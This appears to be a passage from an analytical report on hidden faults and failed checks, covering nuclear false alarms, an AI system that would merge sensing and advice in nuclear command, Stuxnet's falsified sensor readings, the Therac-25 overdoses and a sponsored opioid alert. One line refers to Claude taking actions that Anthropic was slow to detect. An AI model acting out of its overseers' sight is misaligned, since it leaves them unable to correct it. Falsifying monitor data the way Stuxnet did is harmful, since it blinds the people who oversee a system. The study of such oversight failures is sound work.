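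Petrov relied mostly on judgement. He thought the United States would not start a war with five missiles. He also distrusted Oko, which had entered service the year before and had already lost twelve satellites. The reliability rating seemed to him higher than the system could technically give in those conditions. He later put the odds that the alert was real at 50–50. He reported a false alarm less than five minutes after the alert began, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000). Later assessments attributed the alert to sunlight reflected onto the satellites' infrared sensors.

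In an interview in the Sun Journal, Petrov described 80 technicians and 40 officers jumping up and looking towards his post. They were all waiting for his answer, so a sceptic could not count them as 120 separate checks. He was there only because a colleague was sick, and he had spent weeks debugging the system's main computer.

It is less clear how much depended on Petrov. According to the Peace Magazine account, the alert went to the general staff automatically, before he had decided anything. Chatham House says Soviet policy was probably to launch only once an attack had begun, so a wrong report from him would not necessarily have led to war.

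A check also failed that month. On 1 September, Soviet air defence mistook a Korean airliner for an American surveillance plane. The fighter pilot following it reported an anomaly, its flashing lights, but in a very tense year his report did not change the conclusion on the ground. He shot the airliner down on orders, killing all 269 people on board.

### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews saw a rocket rising off the coast of Norway. It carried instruments for studying the northern lights. Norway had launched 607 scientific rockets since 1962, but this one was bigger than any before it and looked on radar like a Trident missile from an American submarine. The Norwegian foreign ministry had sent Russia a notice on 21 December, but it never reached the radar crews.

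David Hoffman reconstructed what followed in the Washington Post, and Senator Pat Roberts (1998) put the article into the Congressional Record in *NATO Expansion*. The radar operators feared a reprimand for a false alert, but they also feared the threat was real, so they reported an unidentified missile. The general on duty decided it was better to pass the alert on than to be blamed for a disaster. Alarms then went off on three briefcases that can authorize a nuclear launch, and President Boris Yeltsin consulted the other two holders by phone.

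Continued tracking ended the alarm. Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel (1997), in *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert*, write that after about eight minutes, officers could tell that the rocket was heading far out to sea. That left only a few minutes before the deadline for a response.

Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, doubts much of this. In Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020), he calls it highly unlikely that the alarm reached Yeltsin, finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day, and says the Russian system was not designed to launch in response to a single missile. The same page quotes Peter Pry, a former CIA official, who called the incident the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. Pry's claim seems much too strong, because Podvig had talked to people who knew how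 the system worked, and Yeltsin had a motive to advertise his briefcase while the war in Chechnya was going badly.

Hoffman's account of the lower ranks can be right even if the alarm never reached Yeltsin. The operators and the general each passed the warning up because that was safer for them. Under that kind of pressure, another rank in the chain delays warnings but does little to filter out false ones.

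### How often alarms occurred

Hart and Goldwater also counted the alerts that came to nothing. US procedure had three levels of conference, each bringing in more senior people.

| Conference | Who joined | January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat | Duty officers | 147 |
| Threat assessment | More senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
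| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the president | 0 |

There were 78 possible threats in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980, an average of about one every four days. There were also 1,544 routine conferences in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980. Some followed adjustments to the sensors, and others followed signals that looked like a missile's exhaust.

Two of the four threat assessments concerned the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980. The other two concerned real objects. In October 1979 a falling rocket body registered on a radar as a missile. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four missiles in a training exercise, and one of them produced an unusual range of possible impact points.

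No missile attack conference had ever taken place. A commentator on the defence site Warrior Maven concludes from this that claims of a near miss are greatly exaggerated. The table seems to show effective filtering, but people who sort through thousands of harmless signals also learn to expect the next one to be harmless. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote after the 1979 alarm that he was disturbed by the "complacency" with which officials handled such alerts.

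### Dividing up the flight time

Hart and Goldwater put the flight time of a Soviet land-based missile at about 30 minutes. Blair and colleagues say Russia would have less than 15 minutes to respond to missiles from submarines in the North Atlantic, with a few minutes each for detecting the attack, deciding what to do and sending the order. Brzezinski believed a US president would have three to seven minutes to decide.

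The illustrative table below uses those flight times, Brzezinski's range and the six minutes spent on assessment in November 1979. Its other figures are assumptions.

| Stage | Land-based missile | Submarine missile |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the launch | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Assessing the warning | 6 | 6 |
| Briefing the leader | 5 | 1 |
| Deciding | 7 | 3 |
| Sending the order and launching | 5 | 3 |
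| Left over | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 15 |

In the submarine case, an assessment that took eight minutes instead of six would use up most of the time for the decision. The June 1980 conference closed after 32 minutes, longer than a land-based missile's flight.

These deadlines apply only if a leader wants to launch before the enemy's warheads land. Both countries kept this option, called "launch on warning", because they feared that a first strike would destroy their missiles and command posts. A government willing to wait for an explosion would not have to decide on the basis of a warning. So the decision window depends partly on policy, and governments can lengthen it.

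Blair and colleagues propose "de-alerting" missiles so that they take longer to prepare for launch. For example, crews could pin open the switches that let the rocket engines ignite, so that someone would have to enter each silo and remove the pins before a launch. Removing the warheads would take weeks to reverse. Governments would be deliberately adding organizational friction that both sides had spent decades removing from missiles on alert.

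### Safeguards or luck

In a 2017 article in The Washington Quarterly, *"On the Brink"—Really?*, the French strategist Bruno Tertrais reviews the crises and technical incidents that people usually call close calls. He concludes that prudence and good safety mechanisms explain why none of them led to nuclear use, without any need to appeal to luck.

The four alarms give the argument a good deal of support. In 1979 and 1980, the officers had two kinds of evidence, from satellites that detect the heat of a missile's engine and radars that track the missile itself. Brown told Carter that the system corrected errors before they could cascade dangerously. Hart and Goldwater agreed that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because trained people had evaluated the false data correctly.

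This is roughly what *high-reliability theory* would predict. Todd La Porte and other researchers at Berkeley developed it by studying organizations that do dangerous work with few serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They attribute this safety record to leaders who put safety first, redundancy, trained people with authority to act on the spot, and constant learning from mistakes. NORAD did some learning of this kind, since it launched no fighters in June 1980 and afterwards changed the filler message and installed a display of its outgoing warnings.

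Scott Sagan compared that theory with a less optimistic one in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The sociologist Charles Perrow had argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, so their parts interact in ways nobody planned, and tightly coupled, so one event leads to the next before anyone can step in. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they result from the system's design, not because they are frequent.

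The June 1980 alarm fits this description well. A message for testing the lines could turn into a warning of war, and a conference meant to calm the situation led to an aircraft taking off. The coupling was tight because SAC had to start its engines before anyone had verified the data. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* points out that in 1979 the network's design spread the exercise data widely through the nuclear command system. The direct sensor feeds that exposed the error were part of the same network.

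Sagan also thought that the circumstances could easily have been worse. According to the National Security Archive, he argued that the alarms would have been more dangerous if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests, or if relations with Moscow had been worse. The Senate counts give a rough estimate of the chance of such a coincidence. If 147 possible threats arrived at random over 18 months, the chance that a new one would begin during a given half hour was about 1 in 180. That risk is small for any single alarm, but it would be higher in a crisis, when both sides might be moving forces and holding exercises.

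In a crisis, an alert in one country could also trigger an alert in the other. After the 1980 alarms, reporters asked whether Soviet officers might react to an American alert and start a chain reaction. A US official could say only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. The two governments communicated poorly even in calmer conditions. When Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger", Odom dismissed the letter in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert* as the start of a propaganda campaign.

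The record of learning from these false alarms is mixed. Funding for a separate test computer came only after the alarm it would have prevented. The first fix for the 1980 fault did not work properly, and GAO found in 1985 that false events were still occurring.

Tertrais seems right about what ended the alarms of 1979 and 1980, when officers had evidence that contradicted the warnings. His case is weaker for 1983, when Petrov had to decide before radar could provide much evidence. Political relations were good in 1995, as the physicist Theodore Postol stresses in Common Dreams' *How a Nuclear Near-Miss in '95 Would Be a Disaster Today* (2015). Safeguards that work in calm years may work less well in a crisis, and none of these four alarms occurred during one, although 1983 was tense.

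### Estimating the probability

The absence of a nuclear war is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose that each alarm serious enough for a threat assessment conference had the same chance of leading to a launch. Four such alarms without a launch would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a chance as high as 53% per alarm. Nobody believes it was that high, but even a hundred alarms without a launch would only lower the upper limit to about 3%.

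In 2013, Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler used a fault tree to estimate the risk that a false alarm would cause a nuclear war. A fault tree is a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. Their paper, *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia*, combines the rate of false alarms, the frequency of US–Russian crises and the chance that leaders would launch in response to an alarm. In one version a false alarm can cause a war at any time, and in another only during a crisis. The estimated chance of war ranges from a small fraction of 1% to several percent a year.

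The range is wide because there is no direct evidence for the most important number, the probability that a leader would launch on a false alarm. No leader has ever done so, and the estimate therefore relies on assumptions. It also models alarms as a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a steady average rate. That is reasonable for alarms caused by failing chips, but less so for those caused by another country's military activity, which tends to increase when relations are bad. The estimate is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than as a forecast.

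### One AI system for sensing, assessment and advice

Suppose a single AI system combined the sensor data, judged whether an attack was under way and advised the leader. In 1979 and 1980, officers caught the errors by comparing NORAD's output with data that had not passed through the faulty equipment. If they saw only the AI system's combined picture, they could not make that comparison. They would also lose one of the clues from June 1980, when command posts saw different things, because every post would see the same picture.

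Three independent checks that each miss 10% of errors would together let through one error in 1,000. If the system's later stages simply accept what the earlier ones report, one in ten still gets through. The leader would still receive a warning, an assessment and a recommendation that agreed, and could easily mistake that agreement for confirmation. Petrov faced a milder version of this problem when he checked one Oko satellite against others.

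An AI system's error might also be harder to recognise. The chip produced nonsense, such as reports of missile impacts that nobody had observed. The 1979 exercise data was more convincing because somebody had designed it to look like an attack, and an AI system that was good at producing coherent assessments might make similarly convincing mistakes. Deliberate deception would be even harder to recognise. Petrov's best reason for doubt was that an attack with only five missiles made no sense, and a saboteur who knew his story would choose a more plausible number.

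AI could also help resolve false alarms. Norway had told Russia about its rocket, and software that matched the notice with the radar track might have ended the 1995 alarm in seconds. Faster assessment would also free some of the six minutes in the illustration above. The command could use that time for checking, or it could shorten the whole process instead.

The main danger is therefore the loss of separate routes for information, which can be preserved fairly simply. Officers could continue to see the raw sensor data, and a system with different developers and inputs could provide a second assessment. Hart and Goldwater recommended in 1980 that the people who determine whether the country is under attack should stay separate from those who respond. Using a single AI system for both tasks would undo that separation, even if two different officers signed off on its output. Chatham House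 sensibly wants commanders to encourage duty officers to think creatively about their systems and understand their limits, but an officer with three minutes and no other source of data would have little basis for questioning the system.

### Rules on human control

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was a political commitment and gave neither side a way to verify that the other was keeping it. Congress included a related principle in the US defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, which makes it American policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision.

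Both texts focus on the decision and the steps after it. In all four alarms, people kept control of that decision, and the errors were in the information they had received beforehand. In its broader 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promises a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decisions as well as executing them. An officer who reads out an AI system's assessment, with no other source to check it against, could satisfy that wording.

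## Stuxnet and Therac-25: faults blamed on the wrong cause

The officers who dismissed NORAD's false alarms had other data that contradicted the warning. By contrast, people at an Iranian uranium plant and at several North American cancer clinics could see broken machines and burned patients, but their instruments showed nothing to explain the damage. Neither case involved AI. Stuxnet was hidden human sabotage, and the Therac-25 overdoses came from hidden error. In both cases, people blamed the wrong cause for the damage they saw.

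### A plant where machines often broke

Iran's plant at Natanz enriches uranium in centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin very fast to separate uranium gas by weight. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes the model Iran used, the IR-1, as an obsolete European design that Iran could never run reliably. Iran tolerated constant breakages because it could build centrifuges faster than they failed.

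A protection system isolated each failing centrifuge so that the others could keep running, which made broken centrifuges an ordinary sight in the control room. They appeared on the screens as grey dots among green ones. Two grey dots are visible in an official press photograph of President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad's visit in 2008.

The Stuxnet worm took over the industrial controllers at the plant. An early version raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges, which stresses their rotors. It recorded a short stretch of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop, so the operators' screens and any automatic alarms received old data while the pressure rose.

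A later version, from 2009, changed the speed of the rotors about once a month, for less than an hour each time. Rotor speed is normally constant, and the software had suspended the program that updated the speed reading, so any screen displaying it would have kept showing the value from before the attack. The software did not replay a recording, although Langner says most published accounts claim that it did.

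The operators, the alarms and the plant's own control program all depended on the same corrupted signals, so for this purpose they amounted to one check. The sound of the centrifuges remained an independent source of information. Langner thinks experienced staff could have heard at least 164 of them slowing almost to a stop and speeding up again if they had taken off their ear protection.

He also thinks the attackers kept the damage small on purpose. They could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once, but Iranian engineers would then have examined the wreckage and found the cause fairly easily. The attackers instead shortened the lives of machines that already broke often, which gave the engineers a false explanation they had good reason to believe.

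### What the inspectors saw

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, visit the enrichment plant at Natanz to check that Iran isn't diverting uranium to weapons, and they also count the centrifuges. One section of the plant had 18 cascades, which are groups of 164 connected centrifuges. The number of cascades enriching uranium fell from twelve in June 2009 to six by November. By the end of January 2010, Iran had disconnected centrifuges in eleven of the 18.

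In March 2010, Albright and Walrond pointed out in *Supplement to Iran's Gas Centrifuge Program* that the agency did not know why, and that Iran had no duty to explain. They wondered whether Iran was repairing the machines or moving them to another site. Total output was misleading, since monthly production had risen from 86 to 117 kilograms in the latest reporting period, and they thought the plant appeared to be working better than in 2009.

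*Technical setbacks cause Iran to falter in push to enrich uranium* (Warrick and Kessler, Washington Post, February 2010) reported several explanations for the plant's troubles. A draft study by the Institute for Science and International Security blamed poor design and Iran's haste to install machines before it could run them properly. Another analyst said Iran was doing "a really bad job" of copying old European technology. A former US official suspected that Iran was hiding its true production.

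The think tank did not rule out sabotage, but it pictured foreign agencies slipping defective or bugged parts into Iran's smuggling networks. This was a sensible guess, since it had happened before. An engineer who followed it up would have inspected the hardware, but the fault was in the software that controlled it.

These analysts had noticed a large anomaly. *Iran's Nuclear Setbacks*, a US Institute of Peace article, puts the normal centrifuge failure rate at about 10% a year. With some 8,700 centrifuges installed, Iran should have lost at most about 220 in three months. It seems to have lost about 1,000 in a period not much longer.

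### Discovery from outside the plant

In 2007, someone submitted the early version to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malicious software, but no anti-virus company understood what it was. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) concludes that the attack on the valves was apparently under way by late that year. The operation therefore ran for about two and a half years before anyone identified it.

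The later version of Stuxnet led to its discovery. Unlike the early version, it could spread by itself, and it used previously unknown flaws in Windows that were bound to interest anti-virus researchers. VirusBlokAda, a little-known Belarusian company, found it almost by accident in 2010. That September, Langner's team announced that the target was Iran's nuclear programme. Langner recalls that for months "nobody wanted to believe" this. He thinks the early version might never have been discovered without the later one.

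Iranian officials gave inconsistent accounts. In November 2010 the head of Iran's atomic energy organization said that vigilant staff had found the virus and prevented any harm. A few days later Ahmadinejad said it had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. A former member of Iran's computer emergency team told Langner that the team had done no testing of its own in 2010 and had been following the findings of Langner's team. No account by an operator seems to have been published, so any claim about what the Natanz staff blamed in those months is partly guesswork.

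The number of centrifuges lost to Stuxnet is also an estimate. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, inferred from the IAEA's figures that Iran had replaced about 1,000, and called Stuxnet a reasonable explanation. But they could not confirm that the plant used the particular equipment Stuxnet looked for, and they could not rule out a batch of badly made parts as the cause. The Institute for Science and International Security (2011) later stated without qualification that the malware had led to the loss of about 1,000. In 2013, Langner still acknowledged that the problems recorded in 2009 could in theory have had a different cause. The timing and the code make Stuxnet by far the most likely cause, but outsiders have had to infer this without examining the broken machines.

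### Six radiation overdoses

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays. Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had installed eleven of them, five in the United States and six in Canada. To make X-rays, the machine used an electron beam about 100 times stronger than the one used in electron treatment, and a turntable moved a metal target and a filter into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on without the target and filter in place, it could kill the patient. The older Therac-20 had separate hardware to prevent this, but AECL left most of that job to software in the Therac-25.

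*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the six known overdoses from lawsuits and regulators' files. A normal treatment was about 200 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), but most of these patients probably received many thousands.

In June 1985, a 61-year-old woman being treated with the Therac-25 in Marietta, Georgia, felt intense heat and told the technician, "You burned me." The technician replied that this was impossible. Her doctor at first attributed the reddened skin to her disease or a normal reaction, and the clinic kept treating her with the same machine. About two weeks later, a matching patch appeared on her back, as if a burn had gone through her body. The clinic's physicist, Tim Still, asked the manufacturer, AECL, whether the machine could fire its beam without spreading it out, and its engineers said it could not. He later estimated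 that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads. She lost her breast and the use of her arm.

In July 1985, a Therac-25 in Hamilton, Ontario, stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator followed standard practice and pressed the key to proceed, four times in all, with the same result each time. The patient described a tingling shock in her hip. A technician found nothing wrong, and the clinic treated six more people that day.

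This time AECL did investigate. It could not reproduce the fault, but suspected a small switch that signalled the turntable's position. AECL redesigned that part of the machine and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. But it admitted to the US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), that it could only suspect the cause. It warned some other users to check the turntable, but didn't tell them that a patient had been hurt.

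In December 1985, a woman in Yakima, Washington, developed red stripes on her hip. The staff suspected the slotted trays that helped shape the beam, but someone had already thrown hers away. They ruled out chemotherapy as the cause. When they learned that she slept with a heating pad, they X-rayed it and found that its wires did not match the stripes.

The hospital then wrote to AECL. The company replied on 24 February 1986 with two pages of technical reasons why an overdose was impossible, and added that there had "apparently been no other instances of similar damage". The staff recorded the cause as unknown. Their physicist later said they had not suspected the machine partly because AECL had claimed a safety improvement after Hamilton.

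In March 1986, less than four weeks after that letter, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electron. The machine stopped, displaying "Malfunction 54" and a dose reading far below the prescribed amount. She pressed the key to proceed. In the shielded treatment room, her patient had felt something like an electric shock and was trying to get up when the beam hit him again. The video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so she learned of this only when he pounded on the door.

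A doctor suspected an electric shock. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the message. Fritz Hager, the clinic's physicist, said they told him AECL knew of no overdoses from the machine. They suggested an electrical problem, and the clinic had an independent engineering firm look for one. The firm found none, so the clinic put the machine back into service on 7 April.

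**Tyler, April 1986.** Four days later the same operator corrected the same typing mistake for another patient and got the same message. This time the intercom was working, and she heard him moaning. He said he had felt fire on the side of his face. He died within three weeks, and the patient from March died that summer.

In January 1987, nine months after the software fault at Tyler came to light, a patient at Yakima who was due to receive 86 rads in total got perhaps 8,000 to 10,000. The display showed only the 7 rads from two earlier positioning exposures. His burn developed the same striped pattern as the unexplained burn from 1985, so the hospital re-examined that earlier patient and concluded that she had been overdosed too. The man, who already had terminal cancer, died in April from complications of the overdose.

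### Finding the software faults

Hager took the Tyler machine out of service immediately after the April overdose. The operator remembered exactly what she had typed, and together they tried to reproduce Malfunction 54. They eventually found that it depended on how quickly she edited the prescription. If an operator corrected it within about eight seconds, as a practised one would, the software could miss the change. Part of the machine then remained set for X-rays while the turntable moved to the position for electrons.

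AECL's engineer also tried to reproduce the fault, and failed until Hager explained how fast he had to type. This is probably a large part of why earlier tests found nothing. The machine had run for thousands of hours in the factory and in hospitals, but the fault occurred only when an operator made a particular mistake and corrected it quickly.

The overdose at Yakima in 1987 had a different cause. AECL checked the hardware for a week before it found another software flaw, which occasionally let the machine skip its check of the turntable. An FDA official thought the Hamilton accident had probably happened the same way. If he was right, AECL had redesigned the switch and left the actual fault in place. Leveson and Turner think the software was a more likely cause than the switch, but nobody can now establish what went wrong at Marietta, at Hamilton or in the first Yakima case.

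### How misattribution works

In nearly every case, someone had an ordinary explanation that fit the evidence fairly well. Old centrifuges break, and radiotherapy reddens skin. Such explanations are usually right, so engineers have good reason not to suspect sabotage after every breakdown.

Bayes' rule shows how this reasonable habit goes wrong. In terms of odds, it is

odds of a hidden fault after a report = odds before × how many times likelier the report is if the fault exists.

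Suppose, for illustration, that a clinic puts the chance of a dangerous fault in its machine at one in 1,000, and that an unexplained burn is 20 times likelier if there is such a fault. After one burn, the chance is still only about 2%. X-raying the heating pad is then a sensible thing to do. But somebody who knew of two such burns, at different clinics with the same model, would put the chance at about 29%, and with three it would be 89%. (This assumes that the burns had no other cause in common.)

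By January 1986 three clinics had each seen one burn, but each knew only of its own because AECL had not told them about the others. The company's assurances that no other clinic had had trouble gave a physicist reason to think it even less likely that the machine was at fault.

AECL was the obvious place to connect the accident reports, but Leveson and Turner found no sign that it had a procedure for following them up. The Marietta patient sued in November 1985, yet AECL's quality manager said the company learned of the suit in March 1986. US rules required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries. Congress's audit office found that the FDA learned of fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures in hospitals. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that nobody ever officially investigated the accidents. The clinics mostly learned about one another's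 patients through personal contacts. When they formed a users' group in 1986 and complained about the lack of information, AECL's representative said the company did not want to spread rumours.

Natanz had a similar gap. The IAEA's inspectors had to account for uranium, not diagnose breakdowns, and Iran had never let them examine the control equipment closely. The people who diagnosed Stuxnet did so by analyzing the software. They worked in other countries and had no responsibility for the plant.

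A saboteur can also lower the multiplier in the formula by making centrifuges break the way worn ones do. An engineer who examines a broken centrifuge then learns almost nothing about whether it was sabotaged. At Natanz, the unusual *rate* of breakages was still informative, but only to someone who compared it with the normal rate and took the possibility of malicious software seriously.

False readings made the ordinary explanation look stronger than it was. Stuxnet changed how the centrifuges ran and corrupted the data about them. In the Tyler overdoses, the beam was so intense that it overwhelmed the sensors measuring it, and they gave a low reading that gave operators reason to think the patient needed more radiation. Both were common-cause failures, because the cause of the damage also corrupted the readings that should have revealed it.

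Clinic staff had further reasons to trust the machine. One Tyler operator was told in training that it had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, which staff assumed were harmless underdoses. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, though it is hard to see what evidence could support that figure.

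One wrong diagnosis can also lead to another. After the supposed repair at Hamilton, AECL claimed a 100,000-fold improvement, which helped persuade Yakima's staff that something other than the machine had burned their patient. By the first Tyler accident, AECL could cite a clean record because it had misdiagnosed the earlier accidents.

The same difficulty arises later with an analyst's unheeded 2019 note about the school in Minab and with Anthropic's delay in detecting some of Claude's actions.

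### The sceptic's answer

People did find both faults, and a sceptic can point out that Stuxnet was very expensive and achieved only a modest result. Its developers needed detailed intelligence on a secret plant, and Langner thinks they must also have tested it on a working copy of the centrifuges, filled with real uranium gas. He estimates that it set Iran back by two years, but the Institute for Science and International Security concluded, in a report quoted by the Iran Times, that Stuxnet "did not stop" the programme or even delay the build-up of enriched uranium. Iran also had a simple form of redundancy, with about 4,000 centrifuges running in the summer of 2010 and another 5,000 in stock.

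Secrecy limited the damage Stuxnet did. If Langner is right about the attackers' reasoning, they had to keep losses within what bad engineering could explain. The sceptic's best point is probably that a hidden campaign that has to continue for years can't do much more harm than people already expect, or they will start looking for another cause.

The argument is weaker against a single large event. The Natanz attackers had to stay hidden because they meant to keep breaking centrifuges. An attacker who wanted to cause all the harm at once would only need to stay hidden until the damage was done, and even an accurate investigation would come too late. Identifying Stuxnet took about two and a half years, and tracing the Therac-25 overdoses to software took about ten months from the first one. Either investigation would be fast enough to stop a slow decline, but too slow to help in a nuclear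 alert that lasts for minutes.

The cost of Stuxnet is also a poor guide to other cases. Langner argues that an attacker who chose an ordinary power station or chemical plant would not need a state's resources, because such plants use standard equipment from a few suppliers, and the attacker could repeat a less reliable attack at many of them. Infiltration didn't require many accomplices either. Langner says contractors unknowingly carried the later version into Natanz on their laptops and USB sticks. Hidden errors cost less than attacks, since nobody spent anything to make the Therac-25 dangerous and AECL had saved money on hardware.

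We should also be careful about taking comfort from the discovery of both faults, since we cannot count the faults that nobody found. The early version of Stuxnet was almost never found. The Tyler fault was found because the same operator had the same accident twice in three weeks, remembered her keystrokes, and worked with an unusually persistent physicist. If those two overdoses had occurred at different clinics, finding the fault might well have taken longer.

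The claim that larger effects attract more scrutiny is partly true. Two disasters at the Tyler clinic got much more attention than one, and the FDA became deeply involved afterwards. But the Marietta overdose was perhaps a hundred times the normal dose, and its size made it harder to recognise because, as the clinic's director of radiation oncology explained, the staff had never seen an overdose of that magnitude. The Hamilton accident led to a recall and a government report, and AECL still fixed the wrong part.

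That scrutiny could have saved lives anyway. A consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent device to check the turntable's position, and the Canadian regulator asked for one in November 1985. The regulator also wanted the machine to shut down fully after a dose malfunction, so that the operator could not press a key and continue. AECL could have taken both measures without knowing which component had failed. It installed no such device at the time and only reduced the number of retries from five to three.

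The older Therac-20 is good evidence for this approach. At the University of Chicago, physicist Frank Borger noticed that fuses and breakers tripped up to three times a week when new students used the machine, then stopped tripping for months. After hearing about Tyler, he traced the trouble to the students' unusual ways of correcting their entries and found that the Therac-20 had the same software bug, but its separate hardware had been blocking the beam. The staff had seen the problem since they got the machine without knowing its cause, and no patient was hurt.

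People do not always have to identify a hidden fault correctly, as long as some barrier works whatever the cause. But that barrier must be independent of the thing it guards against. Three decades after the accidents, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

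## A paid-for opioid alert in medical records software

In a case of hidden human sabotage, Practice Fusion took money from an opioid maker to build an alert into its medical records software that would increase prescriptions. The alert worked as its designers intended, so doctors who used the software between 2016 and 2019 had no sign that anything was wrong. By contrast, people knew something was wrong when the centrifuges at Natanz broke and the Therac-25 burned its patients.

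Practice Fusion, based in San Francisco, gave doctors its software for free and earned money from advertising and sponsorship. About 30,000 practices used it, according to Bloomberg's reporting in the Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020). The alert's sponsor, which prosecutors at first called "Pharma Co. X", was Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin. Purdue's chairman later admitted in court that one purpose of the alert was to raise sales, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Purdue Pharma L.P. Pleads Guilty To Federal Felonies*.

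### What the sponsor wanted

Extended-release opioids such as OxyContin, which release the drug over many hours, are highly addictive. Purdue's leading product was labeled only for severe, round-the-clock pain that other treatments could not manage. By 2015 its average dose was falling because doctors had become wary. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Information* (2020), the formal charge against Practice Fusion, describes how Purdue and Practice Fusion responded.

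The talks had begun in 2013 with a tool that might have protected patients by screening them for a history of substance abuse. The companies dropped that idea and developed an alert to increase sales. They wanted to reach patients who had never taken opioids, switch others to the drug from short-acting opioids, and keep patients on it longer.

Practice Fusion's staff estimated that the alert would bring Purdue 2,777 more patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in revenue. They left these figures out of the written proposal and presented them in person, because they knew they could not legally sell alerts on that basis. Purdue's marketing staff were less optimistic, and their most cautious estimate was a return of $1.31 for every dollar spent.

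In the contract, effective 1 March 2016, Purdue agreed to pay $959,700. The companies also promised to follow national guidelines and not to encourage the use of Purdue's products. Two weeks later the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, published new guidelines on opioids. It advised doctors to prefer other treatments for chronic pain and to start with an immediate-release opioid if they prescribed one. Employees of both companies read the guidelines while designing the alert but left the recommendations out of it.

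### What doctors saw

The alert went live in early July 2016. It consisted of three prompts:

1. The first encouraged the doctor to record the patient's pain on a scale from zero to ten.
2. The second suggested a longer questionnaire about pain. It appeared if the patient had scored four or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain.
3. The third called for a treatment plan. It appeared if the patient had scored four or more twice in four months, or had chronic pain and had completed the questionnaire.

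The doctor could fill in the plan from an alphabetical menu of ten entries. "Opioid Therapy", with extended-release drugs in brackets after it, came between an entry for physical or behavioural therapy and "Pain resolved".

A doctor had little reason to object to the alert, because asking about pain is ordinary medicine, opioids help some patients, and the menu named no brand. The alert was biased because it offered extended-release opioids on the same footing as physical therapy to patients whose pain might be moderate and who might never have taken an opioid. Three officials at the US health department's inspector general's office, quoted in Managed Healthcare Executive, compare a biased prompt to a trusted colleague who is secretly a sales representative. They doubt that a doctor with a patient in the room could tell the difference.

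By the end of November 2016, the alert had appeared during 21 million visits, involving 7.5 million patients and 97,000 healthcare providers. By spring 2019 it had appeared more than 230 million times. Prosecutors use the 230 million figure for alerts in one passage and for patient visits in another. One visit could presumably set off several alerts, so the number of visits may be lower.

### The effect on prescribing

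Practice Fusion admitted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020) that providers who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. In the charge against the company, prosecutors attributed tens of thousands of additional prescriptions to the alerts. The company's admission does not include that estimate, but prosecutors repeated it in the department's *Information* against Purdue, to which Purdue pleaded guilty.

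In these documents, prosecutors did not state the size of the difference or explain how they calculated it. The omission matters because the second and third prompts appeared only for patients in pain. Doctors with many such patients would have seen those prompts more often and would probably have prescribed more opioids anyway. A Purdue document mentions a control group of doctors, which could have addressed this problem, but it is unclear whether prosecutors used it.

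Doctors could ignore the alert, and they usually did. They wrote hundreds of thousands of extended-release prescriptions after seeing it, which is fewer than one for every 230 alerts. If the alert caused tens of thousands of these, doctors would have written most of them without it. A dermatologist who had used the software for five years told Bloomberg that she did not recall seeing that kind of alert. Doctors also override well-meant alerts. UPMC, a Pennsylvania health system, describes a separate trial in which 88% of doctors went on to enter an opioid prescription after a safety alert appeared.

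### A shift too small for one doctor to see

The prosecutors' estimate of tens of thousands of extra prescriptions, spread across at least 97,000 providers, comes to about one each at most over nearly three years. A doctor who wrote one more OxyContin prescription in that time could not have noticed a pattern, and no doubt had a medical reason for writing it.

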